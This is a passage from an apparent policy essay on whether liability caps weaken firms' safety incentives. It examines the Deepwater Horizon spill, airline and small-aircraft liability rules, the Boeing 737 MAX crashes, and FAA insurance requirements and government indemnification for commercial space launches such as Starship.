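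Those costs also rise with the size of a spill. Unlike the gas plant's owner with its buffer zone, an offshore driller that stops a leak a month sooner saves money on both clean-up and fines, even if its damages are far above the cap.

Investigators found a series of poor decisions on the well. BP used six centralisers, although a contractor had calculated with a computer model that 21 were needed. Centralisers keep the steel casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can fill the space around it. BP also sent home a team that could have tested the cement. Then the crew misread a pressure test whose results showed that oil and gas could enter the well. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that many of the decisions had saved time and money, but its chief investigator said he had seen no case in which someone knowingly put money ahead of safety.

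### Whether the cap encouraged risk

Michael Greenstone, then an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Congress that the cap gave companies a reason to cut corners. Greenstone (2010) writes in *Liability and Financial Responsibility for Oil Spills Under the Oil Pollution Act* that a cap also affects where companies drill, because it lowers their expected payments most where a spill would do most damage. It therefore subsidises drilling near sensitive coasts. Regulators can't fully make up for this because they know less about each well than the driller does.

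Greenstone did not claim that the cap had caused the blowout, and acknowledged in testimony that nobody could know what would have happened without it. *A Built-In Incentive for Oil Spills* (Greenstone, 2010), an op-ed from a week earlier, suggests that BP might have inspected its blowout preventer more carefully without the cap. The theory is sound, but it applies most directly to a firm that expects the cap to hold and whose other liabilities are small, and BP was not such a firm.

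Congressional investigators reported that the cement test BP skipped would have cost about $128,000 and taken nine to twelve hours. The rig cost roughly $1 million a day, so the total would have been about $600,000. The test would have been worth that amount if it had lowered the chance of such a blowout by at least 1 in 23,000, counting only the $14 billion clean-up, which the cap didn't cover. Counting BP's full $65 billion bill, a reduction of about 1 in 108,000 would have been enough. If BP's managers had understood the stakes, they would have had a strong reason to run the test with or without a cap, though hindsight makes the size of the possible spill look more obvious than it was.

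Managers may well not have understood how large a spill could be. According to Cohen and colleagues, the model that industry and government used gave 4,600 barrels as the most likely size of a large spill at Macondo, and no more than 26,000 barrels as the total from six leases, including Macondo, over forty years. At BP's eventual cost per barrel, a 4,600-barrel spill would have cost about $60 million, which is less than the cap, so managers who believed the model would have had little reason to think about the cap.

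A contributor to *Resources* went further, arguing that raising the cap wouldn't make drilling safer because the problem was how companies thought about risk. Nathan Richardson, who wrote *Deepwater Drilling* with Cohen and others, replied in the same magazine. Richardson accepted that poor information and bad management reduce the effect of liability, but not that they eliminate it. Larger penalties give a company a reason to fix those problems, for example by studying how large a spill could be. Richardson added that if incentives had no effect, almost no policy would reduce the risk of spills.

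Richardson's first point is persuasive, but the second goes too far. A regulator can require a cement test even if a company's managers see no need for one. BP's case also shows that liability can be a weak incentive when nobody expects the event that would trigger it. In practice, the company was liable for tens of billions of dollars, but this didn't lead it to run a cheap test.

Before 2010 no company had equipment ready to cap a blowout in deep water, although clean-up liability was unlimited and fines rose with every barrel. This is further evidence of neglect. Within three months of the accident that year, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had committed $1 billion to a containment system. The limit on liability for damages was still $75 million, so a change in the limit can't explain the investment. The companies may have realised how large a spill could be, or they may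 have expected regulators to require such equipment, which they soon did.

Comparing safety violations at similar wells off Texas and Louisiana would be a better test of the cap's effect than studying one accident, which can't show how drillers respond in general. Under Texas law, victims can recover damages above the federal cap without proving negligence, while Louisiana has its own cap. The comparison would be particularly useful among firms large enough to pay damages above the federal cap.

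### Managers and contractors

Managers may not bear the full cost of a spill even when their company does. Cohen and colleagues point out that stock options reward managers when profits rise but cost them little when profits collapse. Shareholders can sue directors, though they usually have to prove something close to gross negligence.

Some evidence supports this concern. Earlier research by Cohen and Alexander found fewer corporate crimes at public companies whose top managers owned more of the stock, which suggests that many of these crimes weren't in shareholders' interests. But it isn't clear that tying pay to safety works. A study of 469 American companies found that those with a board committee on the environment were no more likely to reward managers for environmental performance.

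Cohen and colleagues were less worried about contractors. An operator chooses its contractors, works with them repeatedly and can sue them for negligence, so both sides have reasons to take care. This view was probably too optimistic. The judge in the Deepwater Horizon case assigned 30% of the fault to Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3% to Halliburton, which supplied the cement. Channelling liability to BP gave it a strong reason to supervise both contractors, but BP did not supervise them well enough.

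Damage to reputation doesn't seem to make up for limited liability either. In the first six weeks of the spill, BP lost about $38 billion in market value relative to the market as a whole, close to its own estimate of the direct costs. Exxon's loss in 1989 was also within the range of its eventual costs. Most studies of environmental accidents find the same thing, so the loss of reputation may add little to what the firm already has to pay. Reputation matters even less for drillers that don't sell gasoline to the public.

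### Smaller drillers and later reforms

Half of the 32 firms drilling in deep water in the Gulf in 2009 had a market value of less than $30 billion, and many could not have paid for a spill the size of Macondo. Even if Congress abolished the cap, those firms could not be made to pay more than their assets, as with the small onshore producers in Texas.

Cohen and colleagues therefore proposed setting a separate cap for each well, equal to the worst harm it could cause, and requiring insurance up to that amount. Greenstone also wanted any increase in the cap to come with a requirement for proof of insurance or a bond. If insurers couldn't offer enough cover, Cohen and colleagues preferred to raise both the cap and the amount drillers must show they can pay, along with stronger government oversight. They accepted that some small firms would have to leave deepwater drilling, and thought the effect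 on oil prices would probably be slight.

Congress did not adopt these proposals, and the government relied mainly on regulation. In October 2010 it required offshore operators to run a formal safety management system, including training and audits. Cohen and colleagues use a simple model to show why liability still matters. Suppose real compliance costs c and reduces the firm's expected accident costs by b, while complying only on paper costs f. The firm will make real changes only if c − b is less than f. Higher liability increases b, and closer inspection increases f by making it harder to fool the regulator, so each makes the other more effective.

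The government also broke up the agency that had overseen offshore drilling. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged two of that agency's successors, and Democrats and environmentalists have criticised the merger as a reversal of key reforms (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Greenstone warned in 2010 that memories of the spill would fade, and favoured liability partly because it would keep giving companies a reason to prevent spills after people forgot.

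## Aviation: passenger compensation limits and the shield for small-aircraft makers

From 1929, international treaties limited what an airline owed for the death of a passenger. Those limits are now gone, but no study appears to have tested directly whether removing them made flying safer. The best evidence on liability in aviation comes from a 1994 American law that ended makers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. One study found that accidents involving those aircraft then fell by about 11% to 14%, apparently because owners and pilots flew less and took more care. The study shows how people at risk respond when they lose the right to sue, but not how makers respond when they can no longer be sued.

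### From the Warsaw limit to the Montreal Convention

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed that an airline was at fault for a passenger's death on an international flight, but it limited damages to 125,000 gold francs, or about $8,300. The treaty's negotiators wanted to help a young industry attract capital, according to the American court in *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983*. Nuclear companies made a similar case to Congress in 1957. The limit did not apply if the airline's wilful misconduct had caused the accident. Families occasionally recovered more by proving such misconduct, but usually only after long delays and costly litigation, according to *The Time Has Come* (2002).

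| Year | Agreement | Limit per passenger | What lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Warsaw Convention | About $8,300 | Wilful misconduct |
| 1955 | Hague Protocol | About $16,600 | Intent, or recklessness by someone who knew that harm was likely |
| 1966 | Montreal Agreement, for journeys involving the United States | $75,000 | Wilful misconduct |
| 1971 | Guatemala City Protocol, never in force | About $100,000 | Nothing |
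| 1997 | Waivers by many airlines | None | Not applicable |
| 1999 | Montreal Convention | None | Not applicable |

The United States considered the Hague limit too low. McGill University's *Air Carrier Liability* notes that it took nearly half a century to ratify the protocol. In 1965 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw system. To keep the country in, airlines agreed to the $75,000 limit and gave up the defence that they had taken all necessary care, which made them strictly liable up to that sum. The unbreakable limit of 1971 never took effect. American opponents of a later version argued that unlimited liability kept airlines careful.

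Under the Montreal Convention, in force since 2003, an airline is strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury up to a threshold. It also owes any damages above the threshold unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. The threshold was originally 100,000 special drawing rights, a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund. It has been 151,880, or about $202,500, since 28 December 2024, according to *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024), a notice from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. An airline that did nothing wrong could therefore still owe up to $40.5 million for a crash that killed 200 people.

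The old limits also differed from the oil and nuclear caps in that they applied to each passenger rather than to the whole accident. Suppose a court would award $2 million for each of 200 deaths. With a limit of $75,000 per passenger, the airline would owe $15 million instead of $400 million. Fire-resistant seats that halved the number of deaths would save the airline $7.5 million per crash, compared with $200 million if there were no limit. That is a weak incentive, but the airline still saves $75,000 for each death it prevents, whereas the gas plant's owner gained nothing from its buffer zone.

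### Why accident rates can't settle the question

The $75,000 limit stayed the same for three decades while American consumer prices rose about fivefold. Flying became much safer over the same period, but it is hard to believe that weaker liability was the reason.

If international flights became safer after the 1997 waivers, the reason is probably that aircraft, training and air traffic control improved regardless of liability. American domestic flights had already become safer, according to figures cited in *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991). A passenger's risk of death on a domestic jet fell from 1 in 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, and the Warsaw limits didn't apply to most of those passengers.

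A comparison group is also hard to find. The limit depended on each passenger's ticket, so people on the same flight could have different limits even though the airline's safety spending protected all of them. Researchers could compare airlines that signed the 1997 waivers with airlines that did not, but the signers may already have been safer. Fatal accidents are also very rare. If one flight in two million ended in a fatal accident, researchers would need about 700 million flights in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% drop in the accident rate.

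Insurance further weakens the link between damages and care. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* cites an estimate that the world's airlines paid about $2.3 billion for basic insurance in 2011, or roughly 80 cents per passenger. Premiums depended partly on an airline's safety record and maintenance, so a safer airline could expect to pay less, but an airline paying the average premium could have saved at most about 80 cents per passenger.

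### Share prices and passengers after a crash

Insurance doesn't cover the loss of customers, so an airline might still fear the damage a crash would do to its reputation. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, compared demand after accidents with the demand expected without them. They found little or no loss of demand before the United States deregulated airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss afterwards. Airlines' shares did fall after accidents, but by much less than the accidents cost society.

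Later research also found modest falls in share prices. *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters*, by Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, cites a study of 138 disasters between 1962 and 2003. It found that the airline's shares fell by an average of 2.8% within one trading day and the aircraft maker's by 0.8%. For an airline worth $5 billion, a 2.8% fall is a loss of $140 million. Akyildirim and colleagues examined 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019 and found that share prices became more volatile when more people died, but the volatility returned to normal within 60 days. *Turbulence Ahead?*, a student thesis by Businskyte (2025), found no significant reaction to accidents between 2015 and 2025.

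Makers have more to lose when a crash casts doubt on their design. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a maker lost an average of $21.3 million in market value after a fatal crash that raised questions about the aircraft's structure. Chalk concluded that lawsuits and regulation could not explain the whole loss. Still, if 100 people died, the loss would be only $213,000 per death.

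Investors also punish companies that did nothing wrong. *The "Blowout Effect"* (2025) examined a near-catastrophe that cost 19 aviation firms $27 billion, nearly 5% of their market value. Every airline in the study lost value, although none was at fault. A penalty that falls on the whole industry gives each company less reason to be safer than its rivals. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, argue that such price movements reflect short-term trading and don't directly motivate airlines to improve safety.

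### Profits and accident rates

An airline's finances appear to affect its safety. Rose studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that those with higher profits had fewer accidents the following year. An operating margin 5 percentage points higher, for example 10% instead of 5%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones. A separate study of nearly 100 airlines found the same pattern for total accidents.

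For the same rise in profit margin, reported safety incidents fell by about 20% at the smallest airlines in the sample and by 10% to 12% at mid-sized ones. At the largest airlines, higher profits went with more incidents. Rose suggests that size may matter because large airlines can borrow more easily and regulators may watch them more closely.

This pattern fits the theory that firms with little to lose take less care, but it has another explanation. An airline short of cash may postpone maintenance because it can't borrow, even if it would have to pay for every crash. Raising its liability wouldn't relieve the cash shortage, and higher premiums could make it worse.

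### The General Aviation Revitalization Act

Families could once sue American makers of small aircraft over a crash in any aircraft the companies had ever made, however old. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been building aircraft since the 1920s and 1930s. Annual sales of new small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. That year Congress passed a law barring most claims against makers over aircraft that had fewer than 20 seats and were more than 18 years old. The law is closer to a conditional immunity than to a cap, because people on the ground can still sue and a maker loses its protection if it hid relevant safety information from the regulator.

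In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used the Act to study how owners and pilots respond to liability. They reason that the right to sue works somewhat like insurance. Suppose a crash would cost an owner $1 million, and the owner expects to recover half of that from the maker. An inspection that lowers the chance of a crash by 1 in 1,000 is worth $500 to the owner. Without the right to sue, it is worth $1,000, so an owner who would have skipped the inspection at a price of $700 will now pay for it.

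A change in liability normally affects makers as well, so researchers cannot separate the two responses. Here the makers had designed and built the aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so Helland and Tabarrok could treat the design as fixed, although makers can still issue warnings and inspection advice for old aircraft.

They drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the federal registry and followed them from 1982 to 2003. Their main estimate compares aircraft over and under 18 years old, before and after the Act, allowing for model, year of manufacture and the normal effects of ageing. A second estimate uses only the years after 1994 and compares each aircraft before and after it turned 18.

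| Comparison | Change in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Over 18 against under 18, before and after the Act | 11.2% lower |
| Aircraft turning 18 after the Act | 11.6% lower |
| Aircraft aged 17 and 19 only | About 15% lower, not statistically significant |
| An imaginary Act in 1987 | Slightly higher, not statistically significant |

The main result depends on how the model treats ageing, and rises to 19% if the model assumes that risk changes steadily with age. But the two main comparisons rely on different events and agree closely, and the test with an imaginary law makes it unlikely that old aircraft were becoming safer anyway. The fall is 13.6% in the version published in 2012, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

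### More care or less flying

Helland and Tabarrok counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown, so less flying could lower the rate. They conclude that modest changes in how much people flew, and in how they flew, were largely responsible for the fall in accidents. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. Night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67%, though it had made up only about 13% of flying hours. Total hours also seemed to fall, but the change was not statistically significant. The survey behind these figures covers only two years after the Act.

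Precautions are harder to study because the records describe only aircraft that had accidents, and careful owners should have fewer accidents. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on weather, where the owner's precautions should have made the least difference. In this group, the Act increased yearly inspections by 14.5%, compared with 5.5% among all accidents. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Overall, the share of recorded precautions that owners and pilots took rose by about 5 percentage points from an average of 57%.

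The evidence on severe accidents is weaker. In the 2008 version, only minor accidents fell measurably, by nearly 100%, which Helland and Tabarrok consider implausibly large. Their estimate in the same version that the Act would prevent about 58 deaths a year assumes that fatal accidents fell too. In the published version, major accidents without a mechanical failure also declined. Pilots were already risking their own lives in a severe crash, so losing the ability to sue may have mattered more for minor damage.

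The study also can't show whether makers design new aircraft less carefully now that their liability expires after 18 years. The Act removes only part of the incentive to design carefully. If an aircraft flies for 40 years with the same expected claims each year, and the maker discounts future costs at 5% a year, claims after year 18 make up about a third of the liability the maker would consider when designing it.

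Heavy liability may also have made flying more dangerous by discouraging people from replacing old aircraft. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986 and attribute a 90% fall in sales to the increase. They estimate that the ageing fleet then raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt aircraft, which are more dangerous. Recession and high interest rates probably account for some of the lost sales, so the effect of liability may be smaller than they estimate. But liability can still reduce safety by delaying replacement, and the care model leaves this out because it assumes a safer replacement is already in use.

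### When people at risk can protect themselves

Removing a maker's liability can reduce accidents only if the people who might be harmed know they have lost protection and can act to prevent accidents. Owners of small aircraft met both conditions. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the Act, fearing that makers would otherwise leave the industry, so many pilots must have known about it. Pilots could also prevent many accidents themselves, since GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, reports that pilot error is the official explanation for most accidents in general aviation.

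Airline passengers have less control over their safety than pilots do. They can fasten a seat belt or choose another airline, but they can't inspect an engine or decide whether the weather is safe. People under a flight path can do even less, which is a good reason for the Act to preserve their right to sue. A fishing town near an offshore well also has little control over the risk it faces. Helland and Tabarrok warn against assuming that consumers of other products would respond as pilots did, because aviation is heavily regulated and its users get a lot of safety information.

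Even where people can protect themselves, shifting the loss to them is worthwhile only if their extra care prevents more harm than the maker's reduced care causes. Makers of old aircraft had already made their main decisions about them, so the Act did little to reduce their care. A company still designing and changing its product has more opportunities to cut back on safety.

### Limits and government cover after 11 September 2001

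Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a new law limited each airline's liability for the crashes to the insurance it already held. The law, published as the U.S. Congress' *Text of H.R. 2926*, also set up a fund for victims, who gave up the right to sue for damages if they claimed from it. A cap passed after an accident can't change earlier precautions. But if airlines expected Congress to do the same again, they would have less reason to prevent an attack or to buy a large policy, since a smaller one would also mean a lower cap.

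The law set a different limit for future attacks. If the Secretary of Transportation certified that an airline was the victim of terrorism, the airline would owe people on the ground no more than $100 million in total, and the government would be responsible for the rest. The Secretary's authority to certify originally lasted 180 days, but the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* shows that Congress kept extending it until December 2014. Airlines could not count on this protection, because the Secretary decided case by case.

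Insurers had meanwhile cancelled airlines' coverage for liability to people on the ground from war and terrorism. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered replacement policies that paid from the first dollar of loss. Congress based the premiums on what coverage had cost before the attacks, so they did not reflect the full risk. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2014 that the programme's fund held just over $2 billion, while the 2001 attacks had caused about $5.6 billion in aviation losses. The programme resembled the state funds for fuel tanks, which charged careful and careless owners alike.

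The cap probably weakened care less than those funds did, because airlines had less control over the risk. The federal government took over passenger screening and required stronger cockpit doors, which help keep hijackers from using the aircraft as a weapon. An airline whose liability stopped at $100 million would have had little financial reason to install the doors to protect people on the ground, so the requirement made up for the incentive the cap removed. The absence of another attack on that scale doesn't show whether the cap affected anything else airlines did.

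The broad programme ended in December 2014, after private insurers had started offering cover again. According to the FAA's *Aviation Insurance*, the government can still provide policies of up to 90 days if an insurer cancels an airline's war-risk cover. This deals with a sudden shortage of insurance without permanently replacing private insurers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the first in Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019. No statute capped what Boeing could owe. The Montreal Convention covers only claims against airlines, and the 1994 Act doesn't protect makers of large or new aircraft. Boeing was rich enough to pay the claims from both crashes, so it was not judgment-proof in any ordinary sense.

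In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. The aircraft had two such sensors, but Boeing designed the software to rely on one at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. It also had a commercial reason to play down the software's importance, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model.

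A cap on damages for the deaths would have removed only a small part of Boeing's loss from the crashes. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, mainly for compensating airlines and for disrupted production after regulators grounded the aircraft. A 2021 settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice included $500 million for the victims' families, or about $1.4 million per death, and families also reached private settlements.

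As with BP's Macondo well, a company with billions of dollars at stake failed to take a fairly cheap precaution, and regulators didn't make up for it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software, but let it keep flying until after the second crash. A severe failure can therefore happen without a liability cap, though Boeing might have been even less careful with one.

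## Space launch: required insurance and government cover above it

An American launch company must insure against harm to the public, and the federal government promises to pay up to about $4 billion of claims above that insurance. No claim has ever reached the government's share, and no study appears to have tested whether the promise changes what companies spend on safety. In theory, the promise weakens a company's incentive to make a disaster less severe, because the company can owe the same amount whether an accident does $1 billion or $4 billion of harm. Licensing rules partly offset this by directly limiting the risk to the public.

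### How the regulator sets the insurance

The FAA, which licenses commercial launches, calculates a maximum probable loss for each licence. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities*, define this as the greatest loss "reasonably expected to result" from the launch. For third parties, meaning people and property with no part in the launch, the FAA counts any loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance. The result is roughly the worst loss to expect if the same rocket flew the same route ten million times, though a larger loss is possible.

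The FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), written by a committee made up largely of launch companies and insurers, outlines the method. The FAA lists the ways the rocket could fail, the chance of each, where the debris would land, how many people are in each place and how well buildings would protect them. A computer then simulates many accidents and counts the deaths and serious injuries in each. The FAA values each casualty at $3 million, adds property damage, and finds the loss that has a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring.

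The company must buy that much insurance, up to $500 million. The maximum is lower if the FAA finds that insurers don't offer that much at a reasonable cost. A separate policy of up to $100 million covers government property, for which the FAA uses a probability threshold of 1 in 100,000. According to GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012), the third-party requirement averaged about $99 million across the licences active that January and ranged from $23 million to $267 million.

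### The government's promise

The government promises to pay up to $1.5 billion of claims above the required insurance, adjusted for inflation since 1989. GAO put the adjusted figure at $3.1 billion in 2017, and later inflation would bring it to roughly $4 billion. The promise covers licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. Congress has extended this deadline nine times since 1999, according to the amendments listed in PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*.

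Victims can't be sure of this money, because Congress has to approve the spending and the government won't pay for harm that results from the company's wilful misconduct. If a court finding suggests that claims will exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The statute limits that plan to $1.5 billion, without the inflation adjustment, so it is unclear how Congress would provide the rest of the cover.

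Above the government's layer, the company is liable again, and no law requires it to insure against those losses. American launch law therefore protects the company from a wide middle range of losses but, unlike a liability cap, leaves it exposed to the very largest.

SpaceX's ninth test flight of Starship, its largest rocket, in May 2025 shows how the layers of cover combine. Zafar reports in *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval On Condition Of $500 Million* that the FAA required the full $500 million of insurance. The table supposes that the flight did $6 billion of harm and that Congress paid all the cover it had promised. The second company is imaginary and has a $100 million insurance requirement and $50 million in assets.

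| Layer of the loss | Starship | Small rocket company |
|---|---|---|
| Required insurance | Insurer pays $500 million | Insurer pays $100 million |
| Government's layer | Government pays about $4 billion | Government pays about $4 billion |
| Everything above | SpaceX pays about $1.5 billion | Company pays $50 million, victims bear about $1.85 billion |

A small launch company can go bankrupt soon after a failed launch. Virgin Orbit filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, less than three months after its rocket failed on a flight from Cornwall. Federal rules require insurers to pay even if the company is insolvent, but only up to the policy's limit.

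### What a launch company can lose

Beyond its insurance premium, SpaceX would have paid nothing towards the first $4.5 billion of claims in this example. Launch policies must normally cover claims from the first dollar. A company can agree to bear part of a loss itself only if it sets the money aside in advance.

A company has to insure an orbital launch for only about 30 days. After that, the government has promised to cover claims from the first dollar. If a spent rocket stage fell on a town two months after launch, neither the company nor its insurer would normally pay. The company therefore has little liability reason to keep spare fuel for steering the stage into an empty stretch of ocean.

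The launch company, its customers, their contractors and the government also agree to waive most claims against one another, so each bears its own losses regardless of who was at fault. If a supplier's faulty valve destroys a $300 million satellite, the satellite's owner can't sue the supplier unless there was wilful misconduct. The waivers spare the participants from insuring against one another's claims, but they also remove one of the supplier's reasons to test its valves.

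The company or its customer still loses the rocket and payload, and that loss is a much stronger reason to prevent failures than third-party liability. Suppose the two are worth $200 million and have a 4% chance of failing. Halving that chance would save $4 million per launch on average. GAO found that third-party premiums were about 1% of the cover, so the average company was paying about $1 million per launch for liability insurance, and a safer rocket could save it no more than that. Customers told GAO that reliability was one of their main criteria in choosing a launch company.

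Some precautions protect only the public. If a rocket veers towards a town, its flight safety system destroys it. This saves no hardware, and a system that triggers by mistake destroys a good rocket. Sending a rocket on a longer route around an island uses more fuel and doesn't save the rocket if it fails. The government's promise to cover claims above the required insurance weakens the company's incentive to take these precautions, so they depend mainly on regulation.

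### Licensing limits on public risk

To get a launch licence, a company must meet the FAA's public safety limits, whatever its assets or insurance. Each member of the public can face at most a 1 in 1 million chance of death or serious injury from a launch. The total expected number of casualties among people on the ground and at sea can't exceed 1 per 10,000 launches.

The limits on launch risk rely on the same kind of modelling as the insurance requirement, so the two protections are likely to fail together. If the FAA underestimates how often a new rocket will fail or how far its debris will spread, it will set the insurance too low and also approve a launch that is too dangerous.

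SpaceX's first full Starship launch, in April 2023, exposed a weakness in the rocket's automatic safety system. The launch pad's foundation broke up and threw debris into the air, and the rocket then left its planned path. The FAA (2023) wrote to SpaceX that the safety system had issued a destruct command but that the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay. The FAA closed the investigation with a list of 63 corrective actions, including more testing of that system.

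### The Starship debris incidents of 2025

On 16 January 2025, Starship's upper stage broke up on its seventh test flight and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands. Airliners diverted or circled to avoid the area. The FAA allowed the eighth flight before the investigation into the seventh was complete. The eighth flight also lost its upper stage, on 6 March, and air traffic controllers held departures at several Florida airports because of the debris. Nobody was hurt in either incident, and the FAA confirmed only minor damage to one vehicle.

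For the ninth flight, the FAA extended the hazard area from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours for air traffic. SpaceX lost the upper stage again, this time over the Indian Ocean.

The FAA could not raise the flight insurance requirement in response to the two showers of debris, because the requirement for full launches had already reached the $500 million maximum before 2025, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX’s Starship No Longer Fully Reusable, Requires $548 Million Insurance Coverage*. Earlier, while Starship was a prototype making short hops, the FAA had changed the figure as its estimates changed. At one point it required $198 million for flight and $300 million for work before launch, as Business Insurance's *SpaceX insurance skyrockets* reported.

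*What's Happening in Space Policy November 8-14, 2026* (2026) listed SpaceX's fifteenth test flight for that week, and SpaceX planned to try to catch both stages at the launch tower. An upper stage returning to Texas from orbit flies over Mexico, where falling debris could hurt many more people than it could over the ocean. SpaceX's required insurance will stay the same no matter how much this adds to the FAA's estimate of the possible loss.

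### A clean record and what it can show

The FAA's committee counted about 1,000 American launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved member of the public. GAO reported in 2012 that no claim anywhere in the world had reached a government's layer of cover.

The public is protected mostly by where rockets are when they fail, not by how rarely they fail. GAO noted that orbital launches had taken place over the ocean, from sites away from densely populated areas. Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, failed in flight on two of more than 500 missions between 2010 and 2025, and Starship lost its upper stage on three of its five flights in 2025. None of these failures hurt anyone on the ground.

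A launch failure can cause serious harm without leading to large claims. In February 1996, a Long March rocket carrying an American-built commercial satellite veered off course and crashed near a village in China. The Chinese authorities reported six deaths, and many outside observers suspect there were more.

The American record is consistent with effective regulation, but also with a good deal of luck. If each launch had a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, the chance of 1,000 launches without an injury would be about 90%. If the risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be about 37%, and even at a risk of 3 in 1,000 it would be about 5%. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it can't show whether the FAA is meeting its own limits, and it provides even less evidence about losses with a 1 in 10 million chance.

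It also can't isolate the effect of the government's promise, because the promise has covered all licensed launches since 1988. With no injuries to count, researchers would have to look for an effect in spending on flight safety systems or in the routes companies choose.

### How far an error changes the required insurance

The insurance requirement depends on estimates of events that nobody has observed, so errors in those estimates can change the amount required. Suppose a launch has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing at least 10 casualties, a 1 in 10 million chance of at least 30, and a 1 in 100 million chance of at least 100. Excluding property damage, the maximum probable loss is 30 casualties at $3 million each, or $90 million.

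| Change to the calculation | Required insurance |
|---|---|
| None | $90 million |
| Each casualty costs $7.5 million | $225 million |
| Every accident is ten times likelier | $300 million |
| Both of these | $500 million, the legal maximum |
| The threshold is 1 in 1 million | $30 million |

The FAA has put the cost of a casualty at $3 million since the 1980s. Inflation alone would bring that to about $8 million today. The $7.5 million in the table is the value of a life that FEMA, the US disaster agency, used in 2020. The FAA told its committee that casualties determine about 80% of third-party insurance requirements for flight, so the choice of figure greatly affects how much insurance is required.

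GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2017) reports that the FAA's contractors found that the agency had probably overestimated the number of casualties and underestimated the cost of each, errors that partly cancelled out. In 2016 the FAA adopted a better method of estimating casualties, which tended to lower the insurance requirements, but left its estimate of the cost per casualty unchanged. Correcting only the first error may have made the insurance less adequate. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) adds that the FAA didn't reconsider its probability thresholds after changing the method. By 2021 the FAA had worked with an advisory group on raising the estimated cost per casualty to $5 million. In September 2025 officials told GAO that they planned to propose new rules in early 2026, but the 1 in 10 million threshold was still in force that August.

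The industry, by contrast, wants to lower the insurance requirement. The 2024 committee recommended keeping the cost of a casualty at $3 million and changing the threshold to 1 in 1 million. Of its 29 voting members, 26 accepted the report as written, including SpaceX and Blue Origin. They point out that the FAA never based the present threshold on insurance data. In 1996 the agency reasoned that a threshold of 1 in 1 million would produce a maximum probable loss of zero, so it chose a lower probability to ensure that companies bought some insurance.

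This criticism of the threshold is fair, but it only weakly supports switching to one that would cut the insurance in the example by two-thirds. The committee also cites the industry's clean record, but 1,000 launches are too few to learn much about a 1 in 1 million event. A lower requirement would move losses from insurers to taxpayers without making any launch safer.

The committee argues more convincingly that the FAA should be open about how it makes its estimates. The FAA refused the committee full access to reports on the software it uses, and it doesn't give companies a breakdown of the factors behind their own insurance requirements. A company that can't see how a different route or launch site would change its required insurance has less reason to choose the safer one.

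### When the government's promise would matter

If the FAA's estimates are right, the government's promise to cover claims above the required insurance hardly affects companies' incentive to spend on safety. A 1 in 10 million chance of a $4 billion bill has an expected cost of $400 per launch, so making companies pay the bill themselves would not persuade them to spend much more. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is $400,000 per launch, enough to justify a safer route or a better safety system. The promise therefore weakens that incentive most when the FAA has badly underestimated the risk, which is also when the required insurance is most inadequate.

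Starship may already be an exception. Once the insurance requirement reaches $500 million, the maximum probable loss could be far higher, so the chance of a loss reaching the government's layer could exceed 1 in 10 million even if the FAA has made no mistake.

Insurance prices don't show which estimate is right. If a premium of 1% of the coverage limit reflected only expected claims, insurers would expect to pay a policy in full about once in 100 launches, but about 1,000 launches have produced nothing close to that rate. At the licensing limit of 1 casualty per 10,000 launches, expected casualty claims are only $300 per launch, while a typical premium is about $1 million. Insurers also have to cover property damage and their own costs, and keep money available for a huge claim. They may also distrust the FAA's estimates. But if so little of the premium pays for expected injuries, making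 the public safer may do little to reduce the premium.

### Government cover in Britain and France

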